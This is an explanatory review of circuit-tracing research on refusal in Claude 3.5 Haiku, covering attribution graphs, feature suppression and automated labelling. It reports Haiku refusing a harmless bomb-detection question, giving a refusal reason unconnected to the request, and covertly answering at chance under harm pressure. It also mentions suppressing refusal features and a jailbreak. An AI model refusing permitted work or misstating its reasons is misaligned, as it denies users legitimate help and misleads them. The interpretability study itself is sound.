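For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment moved many sensible connections to the top of the list. However, it underweights inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero.

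### Choosing what to explain

The simplest target is the logit of the refusal's first word, such as "I". Its graph will include everything that raises this logit, even features that encourage any first-person reply. An alternative is a margin like the one Arditi and Obeso used, which is the logit of a refusal word minus the logit of a word that would begin a compliant answer.

Each logit is a dot product with the final vector, so the margin between the two words' logits is also linear in that vector, and the edge formula still applies. Contributions that raise both logits equally cancel out.

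Hanna and Ameisen met this problem when they traced the choice between "a" and "an". Only a modest share of the total influence passed through the features for the planned noun. They suspect that much of the rest came from features that predict an article of some kind and so promote both words. Using a margin would remove most of that shared influence, but the result would depend on which compliance word the researcher picked, and a model may have many ways to begin a helpful reply.

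### A toy refusal graph

The following example uses invented numbers and the margin as its target. The feature "harmful request" has a bias of −0.8.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon topic | Harmful request | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Asks for instructions | Harmful request | 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Error node | Harmful request | constant | 0.3 |
| Harmful request | Refusal margin | 2.0 × 1.5 | 3.0 |
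| Weapon topic | Refusal margin | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Helpful answer | Refusal margin | 1 × −1.0 | −1.0 |

The activation of "harmful request" is $1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 - 0.8 = 2.0$. The margin is $3.0 + 0.4 - 1.0 = 2.4$, so the refusal word scores higher.

"Weapon topic" contributes to the margin both directly and through "harmful request". To rank nodes, researchers need a score that adds up all such routes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $\tilde{A}$, the influence over paths of every length is

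$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers routes through one intermediate node, and so on.

In the toy graph, the edges into the margin have absolute values of 3.0, 0.4 and 1.0, which sum to 4.4. "Harmful request" therefore has a share of $3.0/4.4 = 0.68$, the direct edge from "weapon topic" 0.09, and "helpful answer" 0.23. The edges into "harmful request" sum to 2.8, with shares of 0.57 for the topic, 0.32 for the instructions and 0.11 for the error. The bias doesn't count. The total influence of "weapon topic" is then

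$$0.09 + 0.68 \times 0.57 \approx 0.48.$$

The table below lists the influence of every node, along with the margin that would remain if the node were absent.

| Node | Influence on the margin | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.68 | −0.6 |
| Weapon topic | 0.48 | −0.4 |
| Helpful answer | 0.23 | 3.4 |
| Asks for instructions | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Error node | 0.07 | 1.95 |

This small graph starts from four nodes, whose influences sum to 1. The fifth node, "harmful request", only passes on what it receives.

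Removing "asks for instructions" lowers the activation of "harmful request" from 2.0 to 1.1 and its contribution from 3.0 to 1.65, so the margin becomes $1.65 + 0.4 - 1.0 = 1.05$. The model would still refuse, but by a smaller margin. "Helpful answer" has almost the same influence, but removing it *raises* the margin. Influence ignores signs, so anyone reading a graph has to look at the edges as well as the ranking.

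The remaining nonlinearity appears when both "weapon topic" and "asks for instructions" are absent. The input to "harmful request" is then $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so the feature is inactive and the margin is −1.0. Adding the two separate effects would predict a margin of −1.75.

### Pruning the graph

Real graphs are far larger, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune in two steps. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that make up about 98% of the total score. These thresholds, which they chose by hand, typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

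Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. In the toy graph it would be 0.93, assuming that the prompt's words fully explain the other three starting nodes. The completeness score, which is more lenient, averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, giving influential nodes more weight. Both scores count pruned nodes as errors. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55.

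Pruning can remove an important node. In the toy graph, "harmful request", "weapon topic" and "helpful answer" make up 83% of the summed influence, so the usual threshold would drop "asks for instructions", even though removing it cuts the margin by more than half. For a real refusal, it is sensible to prune at more than one threshold before concluding that part of the prompt played no role.

### Labels and supernodes

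Researchers next label each remaining feature. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often make the model more likely to output one, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers also look at their neighbours in the graph.

A single concept is usually spread over several features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries split the concept more finely. The researchers therefore group features with similar roles into a supernode, such as one for "say during". In a refusal graph, a supernode called "harmful request" might combine features for fraud, weapons and drugs. Each grouping is made for one prompt, and a feature may belong in a different group on another prompt.

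### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change a feature's activation in the original and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use constrained patching. They take the recorded MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, change them by the amount that the feature's new activation implies, hold them fixed, and run the model onwards from the end of the range. Later MLP layers respond normally, while attention patterns stay frozen. Adding the feature's writing vectors at every layer during a normal run could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3's output before the feature's vector is added there.

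This design makes part of the test trivial. If a patch reduces "asks for instructions" and covers all the layers up to "harmful request", then "harmful request" must fall by the predicted amount, because the same calculation produced the edge. The informative result is the margin after the patch. If it drops to about 1.05, the original model behaves as the toy graph predicts. If it stays near 2.4, something outside the graph has compensated. Refusal may well have such backup routes, since Arditi and Obeso found that Llama-2 still refused after they disabled six attention heads.

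The tests have gone fairly well on other tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit unchanged, as the graph implied. Across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well past zero to change the output, presumably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

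Other versions of the test measure different effects. Iterative patching recomputes features inside the chosen range, so it includes knock-on effects there but accumulates more error. Hanna and Ameisen used direct-effect patching, which freezes all other features, to check whether the "accountant" feature promoted "an" directly. The effect was much weaker than in the ordinary test, so most of the ordinary effect must have passed through intermediate features. For a refusal, the same comparison could distinguish a feature that directly promotes "I" from one that first activates "harmful request".

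### Tracing with circuit-tracer

*circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski and two colleagues presented in November 2025, automates most of this procedure for open models. The user names a model and a set of transcoders and supplies one prompt. By default, the software traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace back from a difference between logits, such as a refusal margin.

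The software prunes the graph with the algorithm described above and opens it in a browser, where the user can inspect, label and group features. It supports constrained, iterative and direct-effect patching. A set of transcoders can take up far more memory than the model, so the software loads the decoders from disk only as needed. It can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools for finding feature circuits.

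Users can run the same tracing on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. They had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review of the field by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. The review, a joint project of five organisations, reports that other groups reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models.

### Does the stand-in compute as the model does?

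Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Part of the problem is that a transcoder is trained to match the output of the MLP layers, but not to compute it in the same way.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can simplify a graph by leaving out steps that the original model may take. Given an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder's graph contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A CLT reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning it predicts the right output by the wrong steps.

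Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem in arithmetic. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The transcoders instead find separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both accounts may predict the same answers, but the transcoder features don't capture the helical structure.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP layer, in both their reading and writing vectors. These "neuron features" make up a small part of most dictionaries but often about half of all feature activations in late layers. They also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the real MLP layer. Since an edge is calculated from a derivative,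 edges that pass through features that don't match a neuron deserve less trust.

They also claim that only neuron features recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start, but some other features evidently recur too. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, neuron features made up just under half of the matches.

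They also found that a more accurate reconstruction of an MLP layer's output doesn't always make a better replacement for the layer. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a small linear correction. This simpler replacement left more variance unexplained than the transcoders did, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities less. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the text the model produces.

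Transcoders are still useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while almost none of the neurons did. Tracing a narrow concept, such as a particular class of dangerous chemical, may well require a transcoder feature. Neuron features are also rare in early layers, so the part of a refusal graph that detects harm may be less well supported than the part that promotes the refusal words.

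The usual reply to this objection is to test each claim in the original model, but these tests support some claims better than others. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for one step of a refusal than for the whole route from the prompt to the reply.

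### Causes that the graph leaves out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. In the toy graph, the 0.3 from the error node could represent a missing "weapon topic" feature or something unrelated. This limitation matters most on unusual prompts, which transcoders reconstruct poorly. For one disguised harmful request, error nodes dominated so much that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the prompt.

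We can measure how much the graph is missing. On one prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). Larger dictionaries also help, with diminishing returns. But even when a high score shows that features account for the influence in the graph, the original model may not use those features in the same way.

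A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity causes the model's output. For example, if a feature for medical professionals suppresses a "harmful request" feature and the model therefore answers, the graph of that answer would not show "harmful request". Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of similar prompts and including features that are active on either one. Such pairs are easy to construct for refusal, because a small change in wording often determines whether the model refuses.

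Frozen attention is harder to work around. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which of three options was the year World War II ended, and correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step affected which option the attention heads attended to, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Refusal graphs can have the same gap, since at least one refusal feature acts through attention.

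One reason to fix attention is that it makes part of the problem exactly solvable. Researchers have begun to extend the graphs to attention, but nobody had reproduced those extensions on open models when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review. A simpler precaution is to test a graph with attention unfrozen. If an intervention still has the predicted effect, the evidence for the graph is stronger.

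### Can labelling be automated?

Two researchers may group the same features differently, and a persuasive label can make a weak graph look convincing. The work also takes one to two hours per graph. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none sufficient. Three research teams have since proposed better ones.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measure each feature's activation on a few related prompts and use fixed rules to name it. For example, a feature that is always most active on "Texas" is named "Texas", while one that is active on small words just before "Austin" is named "say Austin". On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method sorted 458 features into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version with 21 features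 scored 0.30, although the larger number of features explains at least part of the gain.

They then tested the labels by suppressing the supernodes for one state and amplifying those for another. Gemma 2 2B switched to the new state's capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen by influence alone. These figures use the best of several settings for each pair. Attention could change during the tests. Across subjects, the success rate ranged from 18.9% for painters to 77.8% for book authors.

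*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but its method can also group transcoder features. The method describes each unit by the prompt words that activate it and the output words it promotes, then clusters units that are similar in both respects. One language model writes a description of each cluster, and another predicts the cluster's behavior from it. On the state capitals task, predictions from automatic and human descriptions correlated about equally well with the truth for input words (0.774 and 0.779), but predictions from automatic descriptions did better for output words (0.812 against 0.648). The method also found clusters behind a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice, which is closer to the study of refusal than anything in the other two papers.

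The simplest approach, used in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), is to ask GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and then group the features into supernodes based on those descriptions. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, this method found the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97. In another test, a language model was given a supernode's description and ten features, and had to pick the one that belonged to it. It was right 80.8% of the time for automatic supernodes about the same size as human-made ones, and 66.6% of the time for the human-made ones. A heavily pruned graph costs about five cents to label. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

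These results come mostly from factual questions, where the expected intermediate step, such as "Texas", is known in advance. Refusals have no agreed intermediate step to check the labels against. High description scores don't establish that the labels are correct either, because earlier work cited by Birardi and Paulo found that these scores can be similar for trained and randomly initialised models. Birardi and Paulo's own swap test is more demanding because it checks what a group of features does.

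Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabeled an arithmetic feature when they checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labeled it "a sum ending in 5", but it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect such mistakes to be much more common among the many gradations of refusal features, for which no complete set of test cases exists.

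## Two refusals traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues chose a harmful request that doesn't name anything dangerous outright. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with two common household products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone but refuses when the request names both, so it has to identify the hazard from the combination before it replies.

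### From two product names to "I"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". The graph starts with features for single words in the prompt, such as "cleaning" and the product names. These feed a group of features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. The danger features then feed a chain of three supernodes: "harmful request", "refusal" and "say 'I' in a refusal". The researchers note that the boundaries between the supernodes are fuzzy in practice, so the model may not go through exactly three steps.

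Some features respond to the chat format itself, in which a human has made a request and the assistant is about to reply, and these also support the refusal. In general, "harmful request" features were often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn, where attention heads can draw on the whole request. Arditi and Obeso found something similar in Llama-2, where copying in the activation at one template marker just after a harmful request was enough to cause a refusal.

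The graph also contains features that normally activate when an assistant warns its user. The assistant and refusal features have negative edges to these warning features, so the refusal suppresses a safety warning the model would otherwise have given. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that it now gives the apology even where a warning would be appropriate.

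### Suppressing parts of the chain

After settling the labels and groups, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in the original model and recorded the model's most likely reply.

| Suppressed group | Effect inside the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | The refusal chain and the warning features weaken | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the danger features stay active | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
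| Human and assistant context | The refusal weakens and no longer holds back the warning features | An immediate warning |

The warning in the first test came late because the researchers suppressed the danger features only on the prompt. These features could become active again once the model had written the product names itself.

The first test shows that this refusal depended on the model linking the two products to a specific danger. This result is stronger than the one for Llama-2, where removing the six attention heads changed little.

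When "harmful request" was suppressed, the model still produced text about the danger but no longer refused. So on this prompt, representing the danger was a separate step from refusing and did not guarantee it. This agrees with the earlier finding that directions for harmfulness and refusal can be distinguished.

The third test supports the negative edges in the graph. If the assistant and refusal features suppress the warning, weakening them should make it appear, and it did. This evidence is useful because inhibition is hard to study with attribution graphs.

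Lindsey and colleagues regard the changed replies as the most important evidence from such tests, since their patching method guarantees some of the changes in feature activations. All three replies fit the graph, but each is one reply to one prompt, and the researchers present their case studies only as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They also pushed the features below zero instead of switching them off. A feature with a negative activation adds the opposite of its usual vector, so these tests may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on it.

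Earlier studies found refusal directions in other models. The Haiku results also support the view that an internal representation mediates refusal, but "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that it may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. The paper adds that Haiku may simply differ from the models in those studies because of stronger safety training.

### A general feature with many specific sources

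A direct request for bomb-making instructions leads to the same kind of chain from a different starting point. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapons features and the chat-format features then jointly activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

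Both graphs therefore start from features for a particular topic and lead to a group of features that represents the harmfulness of the request. To see whether this holds more widely, Lindsey and colleagues examined prompt-independent connections between features. They started from one general "harmful request" feature and looked for features in earlier layers with large weights to it, after adjusting the weights for how often the two features are active together. These included features for assassination, criminals and blackmail, which respond to their topics in any kind of text, not just in conversations with an assistant. They also followed the weights forward from the "harmful request" feature and found refusal features in later layers.

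As a further check, they traced refusals for 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of varied harmful requests, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the prompt-independent weights.

The vectors these features write to the residual stream fell into loose clusters by meaning. One would expect them to be much more alike if refusal were a single yes-or-no switch. Lindsey and colleagues take the clustering as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier, and connect it to work describing refusal directions as a cone rather than a line. They compare the arrangement to a funnel, in which many detectors of specific harms feed a few general notions of harm, which then trigger one or more standard refusals. They don't know whether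 the funnel narrows to one binary choice or keeps separate routes for different reasons, such as violence and political sensitivity.

The evidence for the funnel is weaker than the evidence for the individual refusal. In the suppression tests, changing the model changed its reply. The funnel is inferred from weights, influence scores and the texts that activate each feature, none of which shows what would happen if a feature were absent. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later Anthropic note, calls weights the most natural basis for describing a network in a way that holds in every context, but says superposition makes them hard to read directly. The adjustment for joint activity addresses only part of this problem.

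These weights are also limited to connections at a single token position. The word "blackmail" and the line break after the request are at different positions, so attention heads have to carry the information from one to the other. An "assassination" feature can therefore have a large weight to "harmful request" even if the information travels by another route in most real conversations.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports causal evidence for a similar link in a different model, Gemma 2 2B, using SAE features. The experiments used three harmless requests that the model answers but that are close to the border with refusal. One asked about a laboratory experiment with bacteria. Adding an "infectious disease" feature to the activations on that prompt made the model refuse and mention a potentially dangerous pathogen. Adding a "scam" feature to a question about getting paid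 by a client made the model refuse to help with scams. Adding a feature for a specific harm can thus be enough to cause a refusal, at least in borderline cases. These tests provide less evidence on whether such features act through a general "harmful request" feature.

### Did fine-tuning build the general feature?

Lindsey and colleagues propose that the funnel forms during fine-tuning. In their account, the model learns many separate categories of harm from ordinary text during pretraining, then connects them during fine-tuning to new, general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusals.

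They give several reasons for this. Features for specific harms, such as backdoors in computer hacking, are mostly active on text like the pretraining data. The general features are typically active on text like the fine-tuning data, in conversations where a human has asked an assistant for something harmful. The weights between the two groups of features are positive. Dictionaries they trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features.

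"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" first describes the evidence for this account as suggestive. Its closing discussion makes the more confident claim that the model "appears to have formed a new abstraction" through fine-tuning.

These observations all come from the finished model, so any account of its training history is an inference from the kind of text on which each feature is active. That inference is plausible, but a feature active mainly in chats need not have originated in fine-tuning. Pretraining text includes dialogues, so a base model may already have a feature for one person asking another for help with something harmful.

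The shortage of refusal features in dictionaries trained on pretraining text is especially hard to interpret. Kissane and colleagues found with SAEs that a dictionary's training text can matter more than the model whose activations it learns from. The shortage may therefore reflect the dictionary more than when Haiku learned to represent harmful requests.

A proper test would compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as researchers have done with other models. The suppression tests on Haiku show only that the finished model uses a "harmful request" group to refuse a particular request, which would be equally true if most of that group had existed before fine-tuning.

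### A refusal that didn't depend on the verb

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, described another refusal in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025). Anthropic asks readers to treat the preliminary results collected there like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The prompt spelled out the word "bomb" as separate letters, told the model to put them together, and asked how to make one. Haiku refused in much the same words it had used to refuse the direct request.

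The two researchers had picked this prompt as a baseline for another experiment and expected nothing unusual. Its graph also looked familiar at first. The model assembled the letters into "bomb", which activated features for bombs and weapons. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which in turn promoted "I".

In the graph of the direct request, "make" and "bomb" had combined into features for making a bomb, but in the new graph the researchers found no features that seemed specific to making one. "Make" had a weak effect on one early "harmful request" feature. Otherwise, the features for "bomb" led straight to those for harmful requests.

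This suggested a test that didn't require looking inside the model. If the verb hardly contributed to the refusal, Haiku should still refuse when "make" is replaced with "detect", even though the new request is harmless. The researchers tried this, and Haiku still refused. They then shortened the prompt to a plain question about how to detect a bomb, with only the word "bomb" spelled out, and Haiku refused that too.

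| Request | Ordinary spelling | Letters spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to detect a bomb | Answers, with safety advice | Refuses |

With ordinary spelling, the verb determines whether Haiku answers, but it makes no difference when the letters are spelled out. The two versions of the short detection question differ only in spelling, so the spelling must have caused the change.

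This is the most convincing result of the study, and it doesn't rely on the transcoder being accurate, because the effect is visible in the model's replies. The researchers got the idea for the experiment from the graph. Spelling out the request made Haiku *more* likely to refuse. They had expected it to bring the model slightly closer to complying, and the replies they had seen until then were consistent with that. They give example replies but no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

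### Why the model mentioned "creating" a bomb

When a prompt spelled out the word "bomb" and asked how to detect one, Haiku replied that it doesn't provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the prompt hadn't asked about creating anything. To find out where "creating" came from, the researchers traced a second graph from that word.

In this graph, the concept of a bomb from earlier in the conversation combined with an influence from the refusal the model had already begun. After "I do not provide", the next words have to name something the model would refuse to provide, and making a bomb is an obvious candidate.

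The researchers tested each influence by suppressing it and letting the model continue the sentence:

- Suppressing the group that promotes the word "bomb" reduced the group that promotes "making" to 1% of its original activation. The model now declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". Haiku does refuse such requests, but they have nothing to do with bombs.
- Suppressing the "assistant refusing" group reduced the "making" group to zero. The sentence now continued with "bomb detection", which is what the user had asked about, but isn't something the model normally refuses.

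The model named a different forbidden topic without the bomb concept, and it named the actual topic without the refusal concept. These results support the claim that "creating" came from both concepts together, not from a misreading of the user's verb. As in the cleaning products case, the new continuations are better evidence than the changes in the "making" group because they show an effect on what the model writes.

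The wrong word also shows that the reason given in a refusal may not be its cause. According to the graph, the refusal came first and Haiku then filled in a reason that fit it. The word "creating" doesn't match the request, and a reader would naturally conclude that Haiku had mistaken the question for a request to build a bomb. A commenter on *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* had raised a similar objection to that study's examples, arguing that a model first decides to refuse and only later writes a justification, which is at best circumstantial evidence about the cause.

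### Where the trace stopped

Both suppression tests explain a word in the middle of the refusal, but neither they nor the graph traced from "I" explains why Haiku began to refuse.

One candidate cause of the refusal was a "bomb" feature that promoted several "harmful request" features. The researchers rejected it as a sufficient cause because it was more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answers.

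They then set this feature aside and traced back from the early "harmful request" features. Most of what they found was error nodes, so they couldn't follow the cause any further.

This is expected, since Lindsey and colleagues list obfuscated language among the inputs on which their method tends to fail. The cleaning products are a much easier case because warnings about mixing them are common in ordinary writing, and the dictionary had features for that specific danger.

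Anthropic's guess about the missing cause is that Haiku saw many attempts to disguise a harmful word during training and learned to refuse requests that look like them. If so, a feature for obscured text might feed the "harmful request" features, but the researchers found none. Such a feature may be part of what the error nodes represent, or it may not exist. The graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it couldn't show whether the unusual spelling changed which words the attention heads drew on.

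The guess fits the table of replies, since a model that had learned to refuse disguised words would refuse both spelled-out questions, whatever the verb. But a model would also refuse both if the spelling disrupted the step that joins the verb to its object, and the model refused whenever it failed to identify what the user wanted to do with a bomb. Testing other disguised words, including some unrelated to harm, would help distinguish between these explanations.

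### Labels that looked too specific

Anthropic publishes interactive versions of its graphs that show example texts for each feature. For a few features in this graph, the examples seemed to be specifically about making bombs, which casts doubt on the claim that the graph contained no "making a bomb" features.

The researchers had labelled the features with examples from an internal dataset, whereas the public examples came from open datasets that contained too narrow a range of relevant text. To show this, they wrote new prompts and compared how active two of the disputed features were on these prompts and on the strongest public example.

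| Prompt, in general terms | "Bomb" feature |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombay" | 114.9% |
| A question about "bomb" as slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme with a bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| Programming code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| How to make a bomb | 89.3% |

The feature responded to a username and a piece of code at least as strongly as to the request for instructions. It evidently detects "bomb" in almost any form, including inside another word. The label "making a bomb" fitted the public examples but would have been wrong.

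The other feature was harder to classify. The researchers placed it in the "harmful request" group, but its strongest public examples were also about making bombs. None of their short prompts activated it as strongly as those examples, though some matched or exceeded a short question about making a bomb, which reached 78.8%. A search for a notorious manual reached 88.5%, a question about its contents 78.2%, and a question about making a chemical weapon 67.6%. A longer prompt that combined several such themes reached 110.3%.

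These numbers support the broader label, but less clearly than for the "bomb" feature, because many of the test prompts were about bombs or a book known for explaining how to build them. The chemical weapon question is better evidence because it involves a different harm, and it scored almost the same as one version of the request for bomb instructions (68.2%).

The dispute over labels affects the main finding. Someone who relied on the public examples would have seen a step for "making a bomb" in the graph, concluded that Haiku refused the spelled-out request for the same reason as the direct one, and had no reason to try replacing the verb with "detect". Haiku refused the "detect" version too, which is good evidence that the researchers' labels were more accurate, since a circuit that depended on "making a bomb" should not have refused a question about detection.

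No set of test cases covers every harmful request, so the best available check on a feature's label is to write varied prompts by hand, as the researchers did here, or to search automatically for text that strongly activates the feature. Either method can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is complete.

### The same opening, different causes

Haiku begins its refusals of the cleaning advertisement, the direct bomb request and the spelled-out detection question with the same word, and all three graphs pass through features for harmful requests. What leads to those features differs. For the advertisement, the model recognized a known danger in the combination of two harmless products. For the bomb request, it combined the idea of a weapon with the intention to make one. For the detection question, something about the spelling led it to refuse a harmless question.

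Lindsey and colleagues also traced a refusal unrelated to harm. They invented a person, Michael Batkin, and asked Haiku which sport he plays. Haiku apologised that it could find no record of him. This reply also starts with "I", but it comes from a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input directly from features for the chat format, so they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names and known answers normally suppress them, which is why the model can answer the same question about Michael Jordan.

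When the researchers amplified the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the probability of "I" as the first word fell from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. When they amplified the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question, "I" became the most likely first word, at 54%. Amplifying the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, although the graph suggested that it would.

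Haiku tends to decline factual questions unless something signals that it knows the answer, whereas the cleaning products graph suggests that it tends to comply with requests for help with a task unless something signals harm. Both kinds of refusal begin with "I", so researchers can't tell from the first word alone which circuit produced a refusal.

The difference matters for correcting unnecessary refusals. Haiku already answers the question about detecting bombs when it is spelled normally, so training it on more harmless questions about bombs might not fix the refusal. Training it on harmless requests with spelled-out words would be more promising, provided that the spelling is what the model has learned to refuse.

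## A refusal feature that acts through attention

Haiku openly declined to help in the cases above, but a model can also withhold help by giving a wrong answer with no sign of refusal. A study of this behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Purvi Goel and three colleagues, appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in November 2025. It carried the same warning about preliminary results as the April study of the spelled-out bomb request. The researchers concluded that a refusal feature changes where certain attention heads attend. Tracing through frozen transcoders holds these attention patterns fixed.

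### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel and her colleagues collected 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Haiku answered all the questions correctly without the statements and 48.1% correctly with them. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

Under harm pressure, Haiku's answers were no more accurate than guessing, which would score about 50%. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to zero, and anyone who noticed the pattern could work out the right answers. Random answers therefore reveal less, but they would also be expected if something merely disrupted how the model picks an answer. The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku was withholding answers or its choices were just being disrupted, and in particular whether it reasons in several steps about how to keep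 the answer from the user.

### Queries, keys and attention scores

At each token position, an attention head computes two vectors from the residual stream, a query and a key. The attention score for an earlier position is the dot product of the current position's query with that earlier position's key. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions into the head's attention weights, which sum to 1.

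Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose that feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at the query position, that feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ at the key position, and that $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their vectors in the residual stream. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score is

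$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left( d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j \right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The number in brackets depends only on the model and the dictionary. If it is positive, the pair raises the score whenever both features are active, and if it is negative, the pair lowers it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reaches a similar picture by a different method, finding that high scores arise where features in the query and the key align.

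*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the keys as competing for a fixed total of attention from each query. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by the same amount leaves them unchanged. A refusal feature can therefore shift a head's attention away from the right answer only by lowering that answer's score more than the other answer's.

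This calculation needs features that describe the whole residual stream, because queries and keys are computed from it. Transcoder features cover only what the MLP layers add, so Goel and her colleagues used a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Like a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder reconstructs activations, but its features can span many layers. In the "weakly causal" version, each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. A cross-layer transcoder has a similar structure but predicts MLP outputs. The crosscoder can show which features are present when a head computes its attention scores, but it is less suited to showing how MLP layers produced those features.

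### How Haiku normally picks an answer

Kamath and colleagues applied their method to the question about the end of World War II, where the earlier graph had led only to the letter "B". They found a fairly small set of heads that carry the letter forward. The score of the right option rises when "correct answer" features on its tokens, on the key side, combine with query-side features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is needed. The heads also tend, more weakly, to attend to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

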